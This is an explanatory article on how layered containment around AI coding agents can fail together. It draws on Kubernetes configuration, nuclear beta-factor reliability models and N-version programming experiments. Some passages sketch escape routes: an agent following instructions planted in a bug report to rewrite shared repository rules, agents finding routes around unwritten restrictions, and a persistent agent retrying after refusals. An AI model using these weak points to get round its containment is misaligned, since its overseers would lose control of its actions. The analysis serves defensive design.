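# Common-mode failures in layered containment for AI agents

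## What layers contain an AI agent, and why are they expected to fail separately?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run a command, change a file or call another service. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or something stops it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes a typical job in which an agent reviews a bug report, writes and tests a fix, submits the patch and asks a person to review it. For that, the agent needs somewhere to run code, a network connection, and credentials, which are the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity. With the same access, it could also delete a database or send the company's source code to a stranger.

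Containment means controls that limit what an agent can do, whatever it tries. Companies that run agents usually combine several of these controls, or layers, and expect one to work when another fails. In a common-cause failure, which many writers also call a common-mode failure, a single mistake, stolen key or software fault makes several layers fail together.

Softer methods, such as instructions to the model and human supervision, don't stop everything. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, spent six months on a range of agents and routinely got past defences that consisted of instructions to the model. Human supervision also weakens over time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that users approved roughly 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. The company then gave many of those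 approvals to an automatic classifier, which still misses about 17% of the "overeager" actions it should catch. Anthropic advises building hard limits into the agent's surroundings first and steering the model second.

### Four layers around one coding agent

A company might run a coding agent on Kubernetes, open-source software released by Google in 2014 that runs programs packaged as containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Users describe the state they want, and Kubernetes keeps starting, stopping and replacing containers until the cluster matches, according to its *Overview*. The project's developers are building a dedicated sandbox for agents because an agent needs a persistent identity and a secure place to write and run code that is often untrusted (Kubernetes, March 2026).

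The **identity layer** establishes which agent or program is making a request. Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods. It assigns each pod a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person, and places a short-lived token for that account inside the pod. When the agent presents the token, the API server (the program that handles requests to read or change the cluster) checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended audience and whether the pod still exists, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. A copied token is therefore useful only briefly, though an outside service that checks tokens without consulting the cluster will accept it until it expires, even if the pod is gone. Pods receive these tokens by default, even if they don't need them. The software company Red Hat, in *Every layer counts* (May 2026), recommends turning that off for every agent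 pod, since most of them don't need the cluster's API.

The **permission layer** limits what the agent may do once its identity is established. Inside the cluster, an administrator writes a role listing permitted actions and binds it to the service account. Databases and file storage are often outside the cluster, with a cloud provider that has its own roles. Red Hat's *Using bound service account tokens* describes how a pod uses its token to authenticate the service account to a cloud role and gets temporary credentials in return. The example agent's cloud role allows it only to read a test database and write to one storage folder.

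The **network layer** controls which machines and services the agent can reach. Kubernetes allows all outbound traffic (egress) until a policy restricts it. The standard remedy in Kubernetes' *Network Policies* is a default-deny egress policy, which selects every pod and permits no outbound traffic. Further policies then add exceptions. None of these policies has any effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports them. They also work on network addresses and ports, and the addresses behind a service like GitHub keep changing. The example therefore makes only two exceptions, one for name lookups and one for a proxy that forwards requests to approved domain names and refuses the rest. Microsoft also uses its proxy to keep credentials out of the sandbox of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs cloud systems. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces in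 outgoing requests with a real credential valid for one call to one destination.

The **admission layer** checks a program or configuration before the cluster runs it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server runs this check after the identity and permission checks and before it stores the request, and a single rejection stops the request. In the example, one rule sends the name of each container image (the packaged program) to a separate service that approves or rejects it. The other refuses privileged containers, which have much the same powers as the machine they run on. Kubernetes includes a controller for the image check, but it is off by default. Whoever turns it on must decide what happens when the separate service does not respond. A control fails open if it lets requests through when it breaks down, and fails closed if it blocks them. The sample configuration in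 the documentation fails open.

All four sets of rules sit in one Git repository, a store of text files that records every change. A deployment program reads the repository and applies its contents, using one account with full administrator rights. This is an ordinary way to run a cluster. Argo CD's *Security* says that Argo CD, a tool that does this job, has an administrator-level role by default, although a team can narrow its rights to make changes. It also warns that an attacker who can write to a trusted repository could deploy malicious images, or remove resources from the live cluster by deleting them in Git. Admission rules offer little protection against the deployment account. In a post on version 1.36, Kubernetes (2026) acknowledged that a sufficiently privileged user can delete admission policies. Ordinary admission rules cannot prevent this, the post explains, because Kubernetes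 exempts those policies from their own checks so that nobody gets locked out. Version 1.36 added an early-stage remedy that keeps some policies in files on the API server's disk.

What a bad change does depends on the layer it hits:

| Layer | Rules in the repository | Effect of deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's service account | The agent's token stops working |
| Permission | Cluster role and cloud role | Systems refuse the agent's requests |
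| Network | Egress policies | The agent can open any outbound connection |
| Admission | Image rule and pod rule | Unapproved images and privileged containers can start |

A careless deletion lets the agent through two of the layers and blocks it at the other two. A careless edit is worse because it can widen the agent's access at all four.

### The multiplication argument

Security engineers call stacking barriers defence in depth. Its best-known illustration is the psychologist James Reason's row of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. How often they line up depends on what made them. A straight path through four slices is rare if each slice got its holes separately, but a single punch through the whole block before slicing leaves such a path in every slice.

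The arithmetic behind the hopeful version is short. Suppose each of the four layers lets through 1 dangerous action in 100. The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that every layer lets through, and if the layers fail independently it is the product of the four rates:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million.

"Independently" has an exact meaning here: learning that one layer has failed does not change the chance that the others have. Without that assumption the formula is longer. Writing A, B, C and D for the failures of the four layers, and reading the upright bar as "given",

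P(all four fail) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C).

Only the first factor has to be 1 in 100. The other three can be anything up to 1. If they are all 1, the joint miss rate is 1 in 100 and three of the layers add no protection.

Even a rare shared cause can raise the joint miss rate far above the product of the layers' individual miss rates. Suppose 1 dangerous action in 10,000 arrives while a bad change to the repository has left all four layers open. The joint miss rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten thousand times the 1 in 100 million that multiplication gives. Making each layer ten times better would cut the product to 1 in a trillion but leave the real rate at about 1 in 10,000. Adding a fifth layer configured from the same repository would also leave the real rate about the same. The shared cause here accounts for only 1% of each layer's failures, a fraction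 that reliability engineers call the beta factor.

The miss rate of 1 in 100 is only an illustration, and it is lower than that of Anthropic's classifier. Four independent controls that each missed 17% of dangerous actions would together miss about 1 in 1,200.

Some builders of these systems say outright that their layers fail independently. The security company CrowdStrike runs agents that practise hacking and keeps them inside seven layers. In *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, CrowdStrike writes of the main barriers that "Each is an independent mechanism with an independent failure mode," and calls their compound effect the core of its security argument. This is largely believable as a claim about mechanisms, since a flaw that frees a process from its container does not change the firewall on the network outside. CrowdStrike also acknowledges that two controls, the filter on shell commands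 and the filter on tool calls, do not back each other up.

Separate mechanisms can still share administration. CrowdStrike deploys its command filter "identically across all pipelines", so a mistake in the filter's policy would presumably affect all of them. It also records refused tool calls in the same audit trail as the process sandbox's decisions, which seems inconsistent with its statement that each mechanism produces an independent audit record. Some of the seven layers may also be inactive in any given experiment.

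CrowdStrike adds that none of its offensive agents has escaped so far. That is good evidence that the stack works, but weak evidence that the layers fail independently, since a shared cause of failure can go untriggered for a long time. Testing alone could hardly establish independence. To show with 95% confidence that all the layers together miss fewer than 1 in 100 million dangerous attempts, a team would need about 300 million such attempts without an escape.

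Other developers claim less. Anthropic writes, "Defenses should overlap and complement each other," which they can do even if they share a good deal. Red Hat describes six layers in which "each layer assumes the one above it has been breached", but promotes the fact that all six converge in "a single platform". Buying one product does save work and may well prevent mistakes where the layers connect, but it also gives them a common supplier and probably common machinery. Microsoft stresses that its four enforcement layers lie outside the agent's reach. This is a real gain, but it leaves open whether a single administrator or a single fault can affect all four.

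None of these companies has published a joint miss rate calculated by multiplying the miss rates of individual layers. But calling the layers "independent", or counting them as if each added a fixed amount of safety, implies that calculation. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai have raised a similar doubt about alignment techniques.

### Common causes, single points of failure and cascades

Nuclear engineers defined these terms before AI agents existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Common-mode failure is a narrower idea. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), from the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, requires the parts to fail from a single cause and "in the same manner or mode". If one bad commit deletes both the egress policies and the image rule, the two layers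 have failed from a common cause but in different ways. If a firewall and a proxy both pass traffic to a hostile site because someone copied the same wrong entry into both lists, they have failed in a common mode. Everyday usage ignores the difference, which seldom matters for containment because the agent gets out either way.

A single point of failure is a part whose failure is enough to make the whole system fail. If the company had relied on the proxy alone to keep its code from leaving, the proxy would have been a single point of failure, and the fix would have been to add a second barrier. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Suppose the admission layer wrongly lets a privileged container start, and the agent uses that container's powers to change the network rules of the machine it runs on. The network layer was sound until the admission layer failed, so the fix is to break the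 link between them, for instance by enforcing the network rules on a different machine. Adding a second barrier does not fix a common cause of failure if the new barrier depends on the same thing as the first.

These distinctions work well for pumps and valves, but less well when an intruder is involved. For example, someone might plant instructions in a bug report. The agent follows them and finds a credential that can write to the repository, and a single change made with it opens the egress policies and removes the image rule. The sequence is a cascade, but it is also a common-cause failure because one change disabled the last two layers. The repository is a single point of failure for the whole stack, even though no single layer is. The IAEA definition for digital control systems allows for such mixtures, since it covers "causally related faults" that a single event triggers.

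Unlike accidental faults, intruders also target the part whose loss would do the most damage. An agent may do something similar with no attacker present. Anthropic observes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. A shared part that would break by accident once in ten years may therefore be the first thing an intruder tries, so its accidental failure rate is a poor guide to its risk under attack. For mixed cases, asking which repair would have stopped the sequence is more useful than arguing over the label. If keeping the egress policies in a separate repository, under a separate account, would have kept the network layer working, then the sharing mattered, regardless of the order of events.

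The layers in the example share configuration, credentials, people and software. Their configuration is kept in one repository, where a single merged change can alter every rule. Anyone who holds the shared deployment account's credentials can rewrite all four layers without defeating any of them. If the same few engineers write the rules and review each other's changes, as happens in many small teams, a shared misunderstanding of how egress policies combine would get through review. The shared software, which is the easiest to overlook, is the API server. It authenticates the agent's token, applies the cluster's roles and runs the admission checks, so a fault in it could weaken three layers even if every rule in the repository were correct.

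## How do reliability engineers estimate the chance that redundant safeguards fail together?

The standard methods for estimating how often shared causes make safeguards fail together come from nuclear power. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so every plant has several cooling systems, with separate pumps and valves, in case one fails. In the early 1970s, safety analysts wanted to know how often all of these systems would fail at once. Multiplying the individual failure rates gave tiny estimates, as it does for the four layers around a coding agent.

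A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed why multiplying the failure probabilities of individual safeguards can underestimate the chance that they fail together. On March 22, 1975, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall set the foam seal on fire. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. One reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling systems. These systems had separate pumps, but many of their power and control cables ran together. Operators kept the fuel under water with pumps meant for other jobs.

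The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government study published later that year, accounted for shared causes with a rough compromise: it took the geometric mean of two joint failure rates, one assuming independence and the other complete dependence. For two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1 in 100 if they are completely dependent, so the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000. There was little evidence for choosing the middle. Also in 1975, Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed estimating the degree of dependence from operating records instead. Most later methods build on his approach, known as the beta factor.

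### Root causes and coupling factors

Engineers split a common-cause failure into a root cause, which is why a part failed, and a coupling factor, which let the same cause reach several parts. At Browns Ferry, the root cause was an open flame next to a flammable seal, and the coupling factor was the shared cable route.

The split is useful because the two halves need different fixes. A ban on candles would have prevented that fire, but an electrical fault could still have burned the same cables. Separating the cables protects the plant from both kinds of fire. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, issued rules requiring plants to protect redundant shutdown equipment from a single fire, for example with barriers or distance.

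The usual lists of coupling factors are short, and most entries have an obvious counterpart in containment:

| Coupling factor | Two cooling pumps | Two containment layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same design or hardware | Both have the same undersized bearing | A firewall and a proxy misread addresses in the same way |
| Same staff | One technician leaves both valves shut | One engineer writes both sets of rules |
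| Same procedure | A wrong calibration sheet applies to both | One debugging step turns both off |
| Same location or environment | One flood reaches both | Both run on one machine |
| Same connected system | Both draw power from one supply | Both take their rules from one repository |

The lists also include "same function", since parts that do the same job face the same demands. Containment layers mostly do different jobs, which reduces this risk. However, an engineer's typing error can still affect two layers with different jobs if one commit carries it to both.

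### The beta factor

Suppose that every safeguard in a group has the same probability, Q, of failing when needed. Fleming divided Q into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from shared causes, which the model assumes take out the whole group. The rest comes from causes that affect one safeguard alone:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

There are two ways for all n safeguards to fail. Each can fail for its own reasons, and because those reasons are unrelated, the probabilities multiply to give ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ. Or a shared cause can occur, with probability βQ, which is enough by itself. Adding these gives

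P(all n fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ.

The formula is approximate because it counts the rare case in which both happen twice. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, two safeguards fail together with probability 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.00108. The results for up to four safeguards are:

| Safeguards | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
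| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

The second safeguard removes almost 90% of the risk. The third removes only about 7% of what is left, and the fourth removes less than 0.1% of what remains after that. However many safeguards a team adds, the joint failure rate can't fall below βQ, which here is 1 in 1,000. For four safeguards, assuming independence understates the risk by a factor of 100,000.

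A lower β is not always better, because β is a ratio. Suppose a team halves the probability of failures that affect one safeguard alone, from 0.009 to 0.0045, and does nothing about the shared cause. Q falls from 0.01 to 0.0055 and β rises from 10% to 18%, although nothing has got worse. The chance that all the safeguards fail together still cannot fall below βQ, which remains 0.001. βQ is therefore a better measure than β of whether safeguards have become better protected against shared causes.

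In this model, finding one broken safeguard raises the chance that a second is also broken, from 1% to about 11% when β = 0.1. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same reasoning to shortcomings found at nuclear plants. If a shortcoming could have affected all the redundant components in a system, the commission's analysts adjust the probability of a common-cause failure, and in their experience this adjustment is often a large part of the finding's importance. Similarly, a company that discovers a wrong egress rule has good reason to check its admission rules the same day.

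### Counting how many safeguards fail

The beta-factor model is too pessimistic for larger groups of components, because a shared cause doesn't always disable all of them. For example, a technician might fit the wrong part to only two of four pumps.

The multiple Greek letter model allows for this by adding a letter for each further safeguard. β becomes the probability that a failed safeguard shares its cause of failure with at least one other. γ is the probability that the cause reached at least two others, given that it reached at least one, and δ is the probability that it reached at least three, given that it reached at least two. In a group of four, the probability that a shared cause disables all four is βγδQ. Setting γ and δ to 1 gives the beta-factor model again.

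The alpha-factor model expresses the same information in a form that is easier to get from records. An analyst counts failure events and notes how many safeguards failed in each. The fraction of events in which exactly two failed is α₂, the fraction in which exactly three failed is α₃, and so on.

Measured values of β tend to be around 0.1. In 1985, Fleming and colleagues reported an average of about that size from US reactor records, with large differences between types of component. The commission's 1998 modelling guide, NUREG/CR-5485, lists generic alpha factors for analysts who lack better data. In its figures for a group of four components, one component failed in 95.0% of events, two in 2.1%, three in 1.0% and all four in 1.9%. All four failed more often than exactly three, which makes sense if many shared causes, such as a design fault or a wrong procedure, affect every component alike.

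With these fractions, 1,000 events in a group of four include 950 + (2 × 21) + (3 × 10) + (4 × 19) = 1,098 component failures. Of these, 76, or about 7%, occur in events where all four components fail. So if each component fails 1 time in 100, all four fail together about 7 times in 10,000. The same counts give β = 13%, γ = 72% and δ = 72%. Shared causes are fairly unusual, but one that reaches a second component will probably reach a third.

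For a group of two, the guide's fractions are 95.3% and 4.7%, which give a joint failure rate of about 10 in 10,000. Going from two components to four therefore cuts the risk by roughly 30%, compared with 7% under the beta-factor model and a factor of 10,000 if the components failed independently.

These figures are less exact than they look, because multiple failures are so rare that analysts have to pool records from many plants and use judgement to classify them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), which Fleming helped to write, covers components that still work but show signs of trouble, such as a pump that is leaking oil. If one pump fails while its twin is leaking, an analyst has to decide whether that counts as one failure or two. Analysts usually split the event, perhaps counting it as nine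 tenths of a single failure and one tenth of a double one.

Another drawback of pooling is that an average over all causes may not suit a plant that has already dealt with some of them. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a method that includes the causes of failure in the estimates. This method should suit containment better than a single pooled figure, since a company that has split up its repository but still relies on one identity provider has removed one cause and kept another.

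### Using these models for containment layers

Some writers on AI security already calculate joint miss rates, though mostly for the filters around a model rather than the harder limits around an agent. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) consider a chatbot whose user gives it malicious instructions. They assume that the model refuses 60% of these, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. The product of the miss rates is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, so 6% of the instructions get through.

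They then explain why the real figure could be higher. A judge model may be misled by the same text as the model it checks if both come from one provider, and two filters that can't read Telugu in Latin letters will both let it pass. Reliability engineers would call these coupling factors. The joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best layer, which is 30%, so assuming independence understates it by a factor of five at most. The understatement can be much larger when the individual layers are good. For four layers that each miss 1 action in 100, it can reach a factor of a million.

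*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers for government chatbots. Using a correlation factor, Patil estimates that they would reduce successful attacks by one to two orders of magnitude compared with a single layer. Patil acknowledges that the correlation factor is also an estimate, and that three of the layers depend on understanding what a conversation means, so an attack that sounds ordinary could get past all three.

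In Patil's simulation, four of the layers together caught 72.9% of the adversarial scenarios and missed about 27%. Four independent layers that each missed 72% would produce this result, but so would much better layers that all missed the same attacks. Distinguishing between these cases requires a record of how each layer handles each attack, which Patil proposes to get by switching layers off in turn.

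Analysts should not use reactor values of β for containment. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies common-cause models to groups of components that are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and surroundings. Four identical pumps fit that description, but an identity check, a set of permissions, a network policy and an admission rule do not. Even for reactors, the commission's staff have discussed revising the guidance on which components to group, partly because uncertainty in the modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the risk.

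Layers of different kinds also have no single β. Suppose the admission layer misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000 and the network layer misses 1 in 50. A bad change to their shared repository makes both miss the same 1 dangerous action in 10,000. That change accounts for 10% of the admission layer's misses but only 0.5% of the network layer's. Neither percentage works as a β for the pair, and their average would be meaningless.

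It is better to model the bad change as a separate event, with its own probability and a list of the layers it disables. This follows the nuclear method. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines common-cause failures, for modelling purposes, as dependent failures whose causes are not already in the model as separate events. An analyst who knows that two pumps share a power supply adds the power supply to the model, which is usually a fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of events that make a system fail. The beta factor then covers only the shared causes that nobody has listed.

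Here is how that might look for the example agent, if each layer misses 1 dangerous action in 100 for reasons of its own:

- A bad repository change opens all four layers for 1 dangerous action in 10,000. This contributes 0.0001 to the joint miss rate.
- A fault in the API server opens the identity, permission and admission layers, also for 1 action in 10,000. The network layer still works 99 times in 100, so this contributes 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001.
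- All four layers fail separately. This contributes 0.00000001.

The total is about 0.000101, and nearly all of it comes from the repository. Eliminating the API server fault would reduce the total by about 1%. Moving the network rules to a separate repository with a separate account would keep the network layer working after a bad change to the original repository, and would reduce the total about fiftyfold. The probabilities are invented, but moving the rules would reduce the total more than eliminating the fault for a wide range of values, and a single β would not have shown this difference.

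The commission's 1988 nuclear procedures also make a distinction that applies well to containment, between a component that has failed and needs repair and one that is "functionally unavailable". The second kind could work, but is unavailable because of a missing input, maintenance or human interference. A network plugin whose egress policies have disappeared is functionally unavailable. Nothing in the plugin is broken, so it may well pass a health check.

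### Do the models apply to intruders?

*Reliability and Security* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) reports security researcher Crispin Cowan's argument that redundancy can deal with random faults but that flaws exploited by attackers need different protections. A common form of this argument is that anyone who can defeat a defence can also defeat a second copy of it. Two identical proxies might therefore have a beta factor (β) of 0.05 for accidental faults but close to 1 for an intruder who knows a flaw in their program.

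Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability applies to security even though attacks are deliberate, which some people think rules it out. They compare this objection with an old argument that probability doesn't suit software bugs because they are "systematic". A program that fails on some input will indeed fail on it every time, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. Similarly, an attacker may know exactly what to do, but the defender doesn't know who will attack, when or how. To the defender, the first successful intrusion comes at a random time. Probability in this sense measures how strongly someone should believe that an event will happen, so it can apply to an event that happens only once.

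This seems right, and it is hard to see how else anyone could decide that a system is secure enough. But the argument only justifies using probabilities and doesn't supply their values.

Littlewood and Strigini also show that the benefit of redundancy depends on the threat, so any estimate of joint failure has to specify one. Their example is the 13 root servers that the internet uses to look up domain names, any one of which should be able to keep the service going. Floods and hardware faults at different sites are almost independent, so 13 servers are vastly safer than one. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs 13 times the effort. If all the servers have the same hidden flaw, attacking all 13 takes little more effort than attacking one. And if corrupting one server is enough to mislead the rest, having 13 makes the system less safe, because the attacker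 has 13 places to start.

It also has to allow for a changing mixture of threats. Suppose that 90% of dangerous actions are ordinary blunders, and that each of two layers misses 1% of these. The other 10% come from someone who has studied the system, and each layer misses half of them. Suppose too that the layers fail independently for each kind of action. Each layer then misses 5.9% of dangerous actions overall, and multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.35%. The correct figure is

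0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, or 2.5%.

This is seven times the product. The layers share no parts, but they tend to fail together because skilled attacks are hard for both. If every attacker learns the skilled method, the joint miss rate rises to 25% even though neither layer has changed. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detection separately for each type of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks. They also point out that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it, so the intrusion rate before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

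A persistent agent raises a similar difficulty because it can try again. With a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that makes 1,000 unrelated attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the safeguards failed independently, with a joint miss rate of 1 in 100 million, the chance would be 0.001%. Real attempts are related, however. If the shared weakness is a bad rule that occasionally stays in place for a month, all 1,000 attempts fail in most months, but the first may succeed in a month with the bad rule. An agent that learns from each refusal is more likely to get through than either calculation suggests.

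How well anyone can estimate these probabilities depends on who is attacking. Littlewood and Strigini treat vandalism by large crowds as one extreme, where there is plenty of data and forecasts may work, and a single attack by a hostile government as the other, where statistical extrapolation is close to impossible. An agent that misbehaves without any outside attacker is probably closer to the first extreme, because its owner can run the same model on the same task thousands of times and count what each layer misses. But these counts go out of date faster than failure data for reactor pumps, because new models arrive every few months.

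Littlewood and Strigini don't expect precise predictions, even of how many attacks a given system will miss. They think the models are most useful for comparisons that hold over a wide range of values, and the beta factor gives one relevant to containment. If three layers each miss 1 action in 100 and β is 1% or more, halving the frequency of the shared cause reduces the joint miss rate by almost half, while adding a fourth layer exposed to the same cause reduces it by less than 1%.

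## Do safeguards built in different ways fail independently?

When two safeguards share a design, the usual advice is to build the second one differently. A firewall and a proxy from different companies, written in different languages, are unlikely to contain the same faulty line of code. In the 1970s, software engineers turned this idea into a method called N-version programming. Several people write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and they fail independently, a majority of them will fail on only about 3 inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and some Swedish railway signals.

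### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions only by email to avoid giving hints.

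Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that this check would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. On each input, they compared a program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any wrong output as a failure.

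Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. At these failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

To check that this was not chance, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and worked out the probability that no program fails on a given input:

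P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

They also worked out P₁, the probability that exactly one program fails. Whatever remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability of a coincidence if failures are independent. Over n inputs, the number of coincidences K should then be close to nP, and

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

gives the distance between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The experiment gave 100.51.

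Similar teaching at one university does not explain the overlap, because one California program failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia program failed on. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does with limited precision. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

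Voting still made the programs more than ten times as reliable on average. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and groups of three with a majority vote failed about 4 times in 100,000. Had the programs failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million, some 30 to 40 times less often than they did. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that reliability varied widely around these averages, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

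### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote these critics at length and answer them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics objected that students had written the programs by whatever method they liked and tested them too little. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. His own group had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed from six programs during development.

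Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. The 200 tests were an entry check, run in addition to the students' own testing. They also argued that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because majority voting fails whenever most of the programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason. In their experiment, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes caused both to fail on the same input.

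Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. Their critics had no measurements to show that a stricter process brings failures closer to independence, though it might well do so. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) later reported a NASA study of programs from several universities. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were among its authors, and by Knight and Leveson's account it reached the same conclusion as theirs.

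Knight and Leveson's original claim was also narrower than its reputation suggests. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience, and said that the result might not apply to other programs. They advised against relying on N-version programming in critical systems until there was more evidence, but did not call it useless. More evidence may not be enough for software that lives depend on. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs.

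### Some cases are hard for everyone

An explanation was already in print. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from all the programmers who might have written a program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose program fails on it. This is a measure of how hard the input is. Two programmers picked at random, with no contact between them, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

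P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result of multiplying the programs' failure probabilities. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So in practice, even programmers who work in complete isolation will produce programs that tend to fail together.

The same mathematics applies to two separately built containment layers. Suppose each misses 19% of the harder half of dangerous actions and 1% of the easier half, which makes 10% overall. Multiplication predicts that both will miss 1% of actions. The correct figure is

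0.5 × 0.19² + 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.0181, or 1.81%.

The formula gives the same result, since the squared mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09² = 0.0081, for a total of 0.0181. An action that the first layer misses has a 95% chance of coming from the hard half, so the second layer also misses it 18.1% of the time, compared with 10% for dangerous actions in general.

The error from multiplying miss rates grows with the number of layers. Four layers like these would together miss 0.065% of actions, 6.5 times the 0.01% that multiplication gives. The error can be much larger if the hard cases are rare and very hard. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an invented program with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen version of the program fails 0.58% of the time. Two versions fail together 0.37% of the time, so adding the second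 removes only about a third of the failures. This joint failure rate is more than 100 times what multiplication gives, because almost all the failures come from two rare inputs that 60% and 70% of versions get wrong.

Unlike the shared causes behind the beta factor, this kind of dependence arises without anything breaking, even between layers that share no parts, so giving them separate repositories and accounts does not reduce it. The earlier example of blunders and skilled attacks showed the same dependence, with the skilled attacks as the hard cases. Measuring θ is very hard because it requires many versions of the same safeguard. The formula also describes an average pair, so any particular pair may do better or worse.

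Using a different method for the second layer can improve matters. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each method have its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. Two layers that each miss 10% overall, with the same 19% and 1% as before, can therefore give quite different results:

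| Second layer's hard cases | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| The same half as the first layer's | 1.81% |
| Unrelated to the first layer's | 1.00% |
| The opposite half | 0.19% |

In the last row, the pair does about five times better than independent layers would. A team could therefore in principle do better than independence by choosing methods with opposite weaknesses. Even if the covariance is positive, the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst case, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*.

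In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the same equation to a model that writes code and a model that looks for flaws in it. He stresses that independence is a property of a pair, so the same checker may be independent of one builder and correlated with another. A supplier who advertises a single layer as "independent" therefore hasn't said what it is independent of.

### The same program, written by coding agents

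Coding agents make Knight and Leveson's experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini. The agents ran on 23 models and wrote in Pascal, Python or Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

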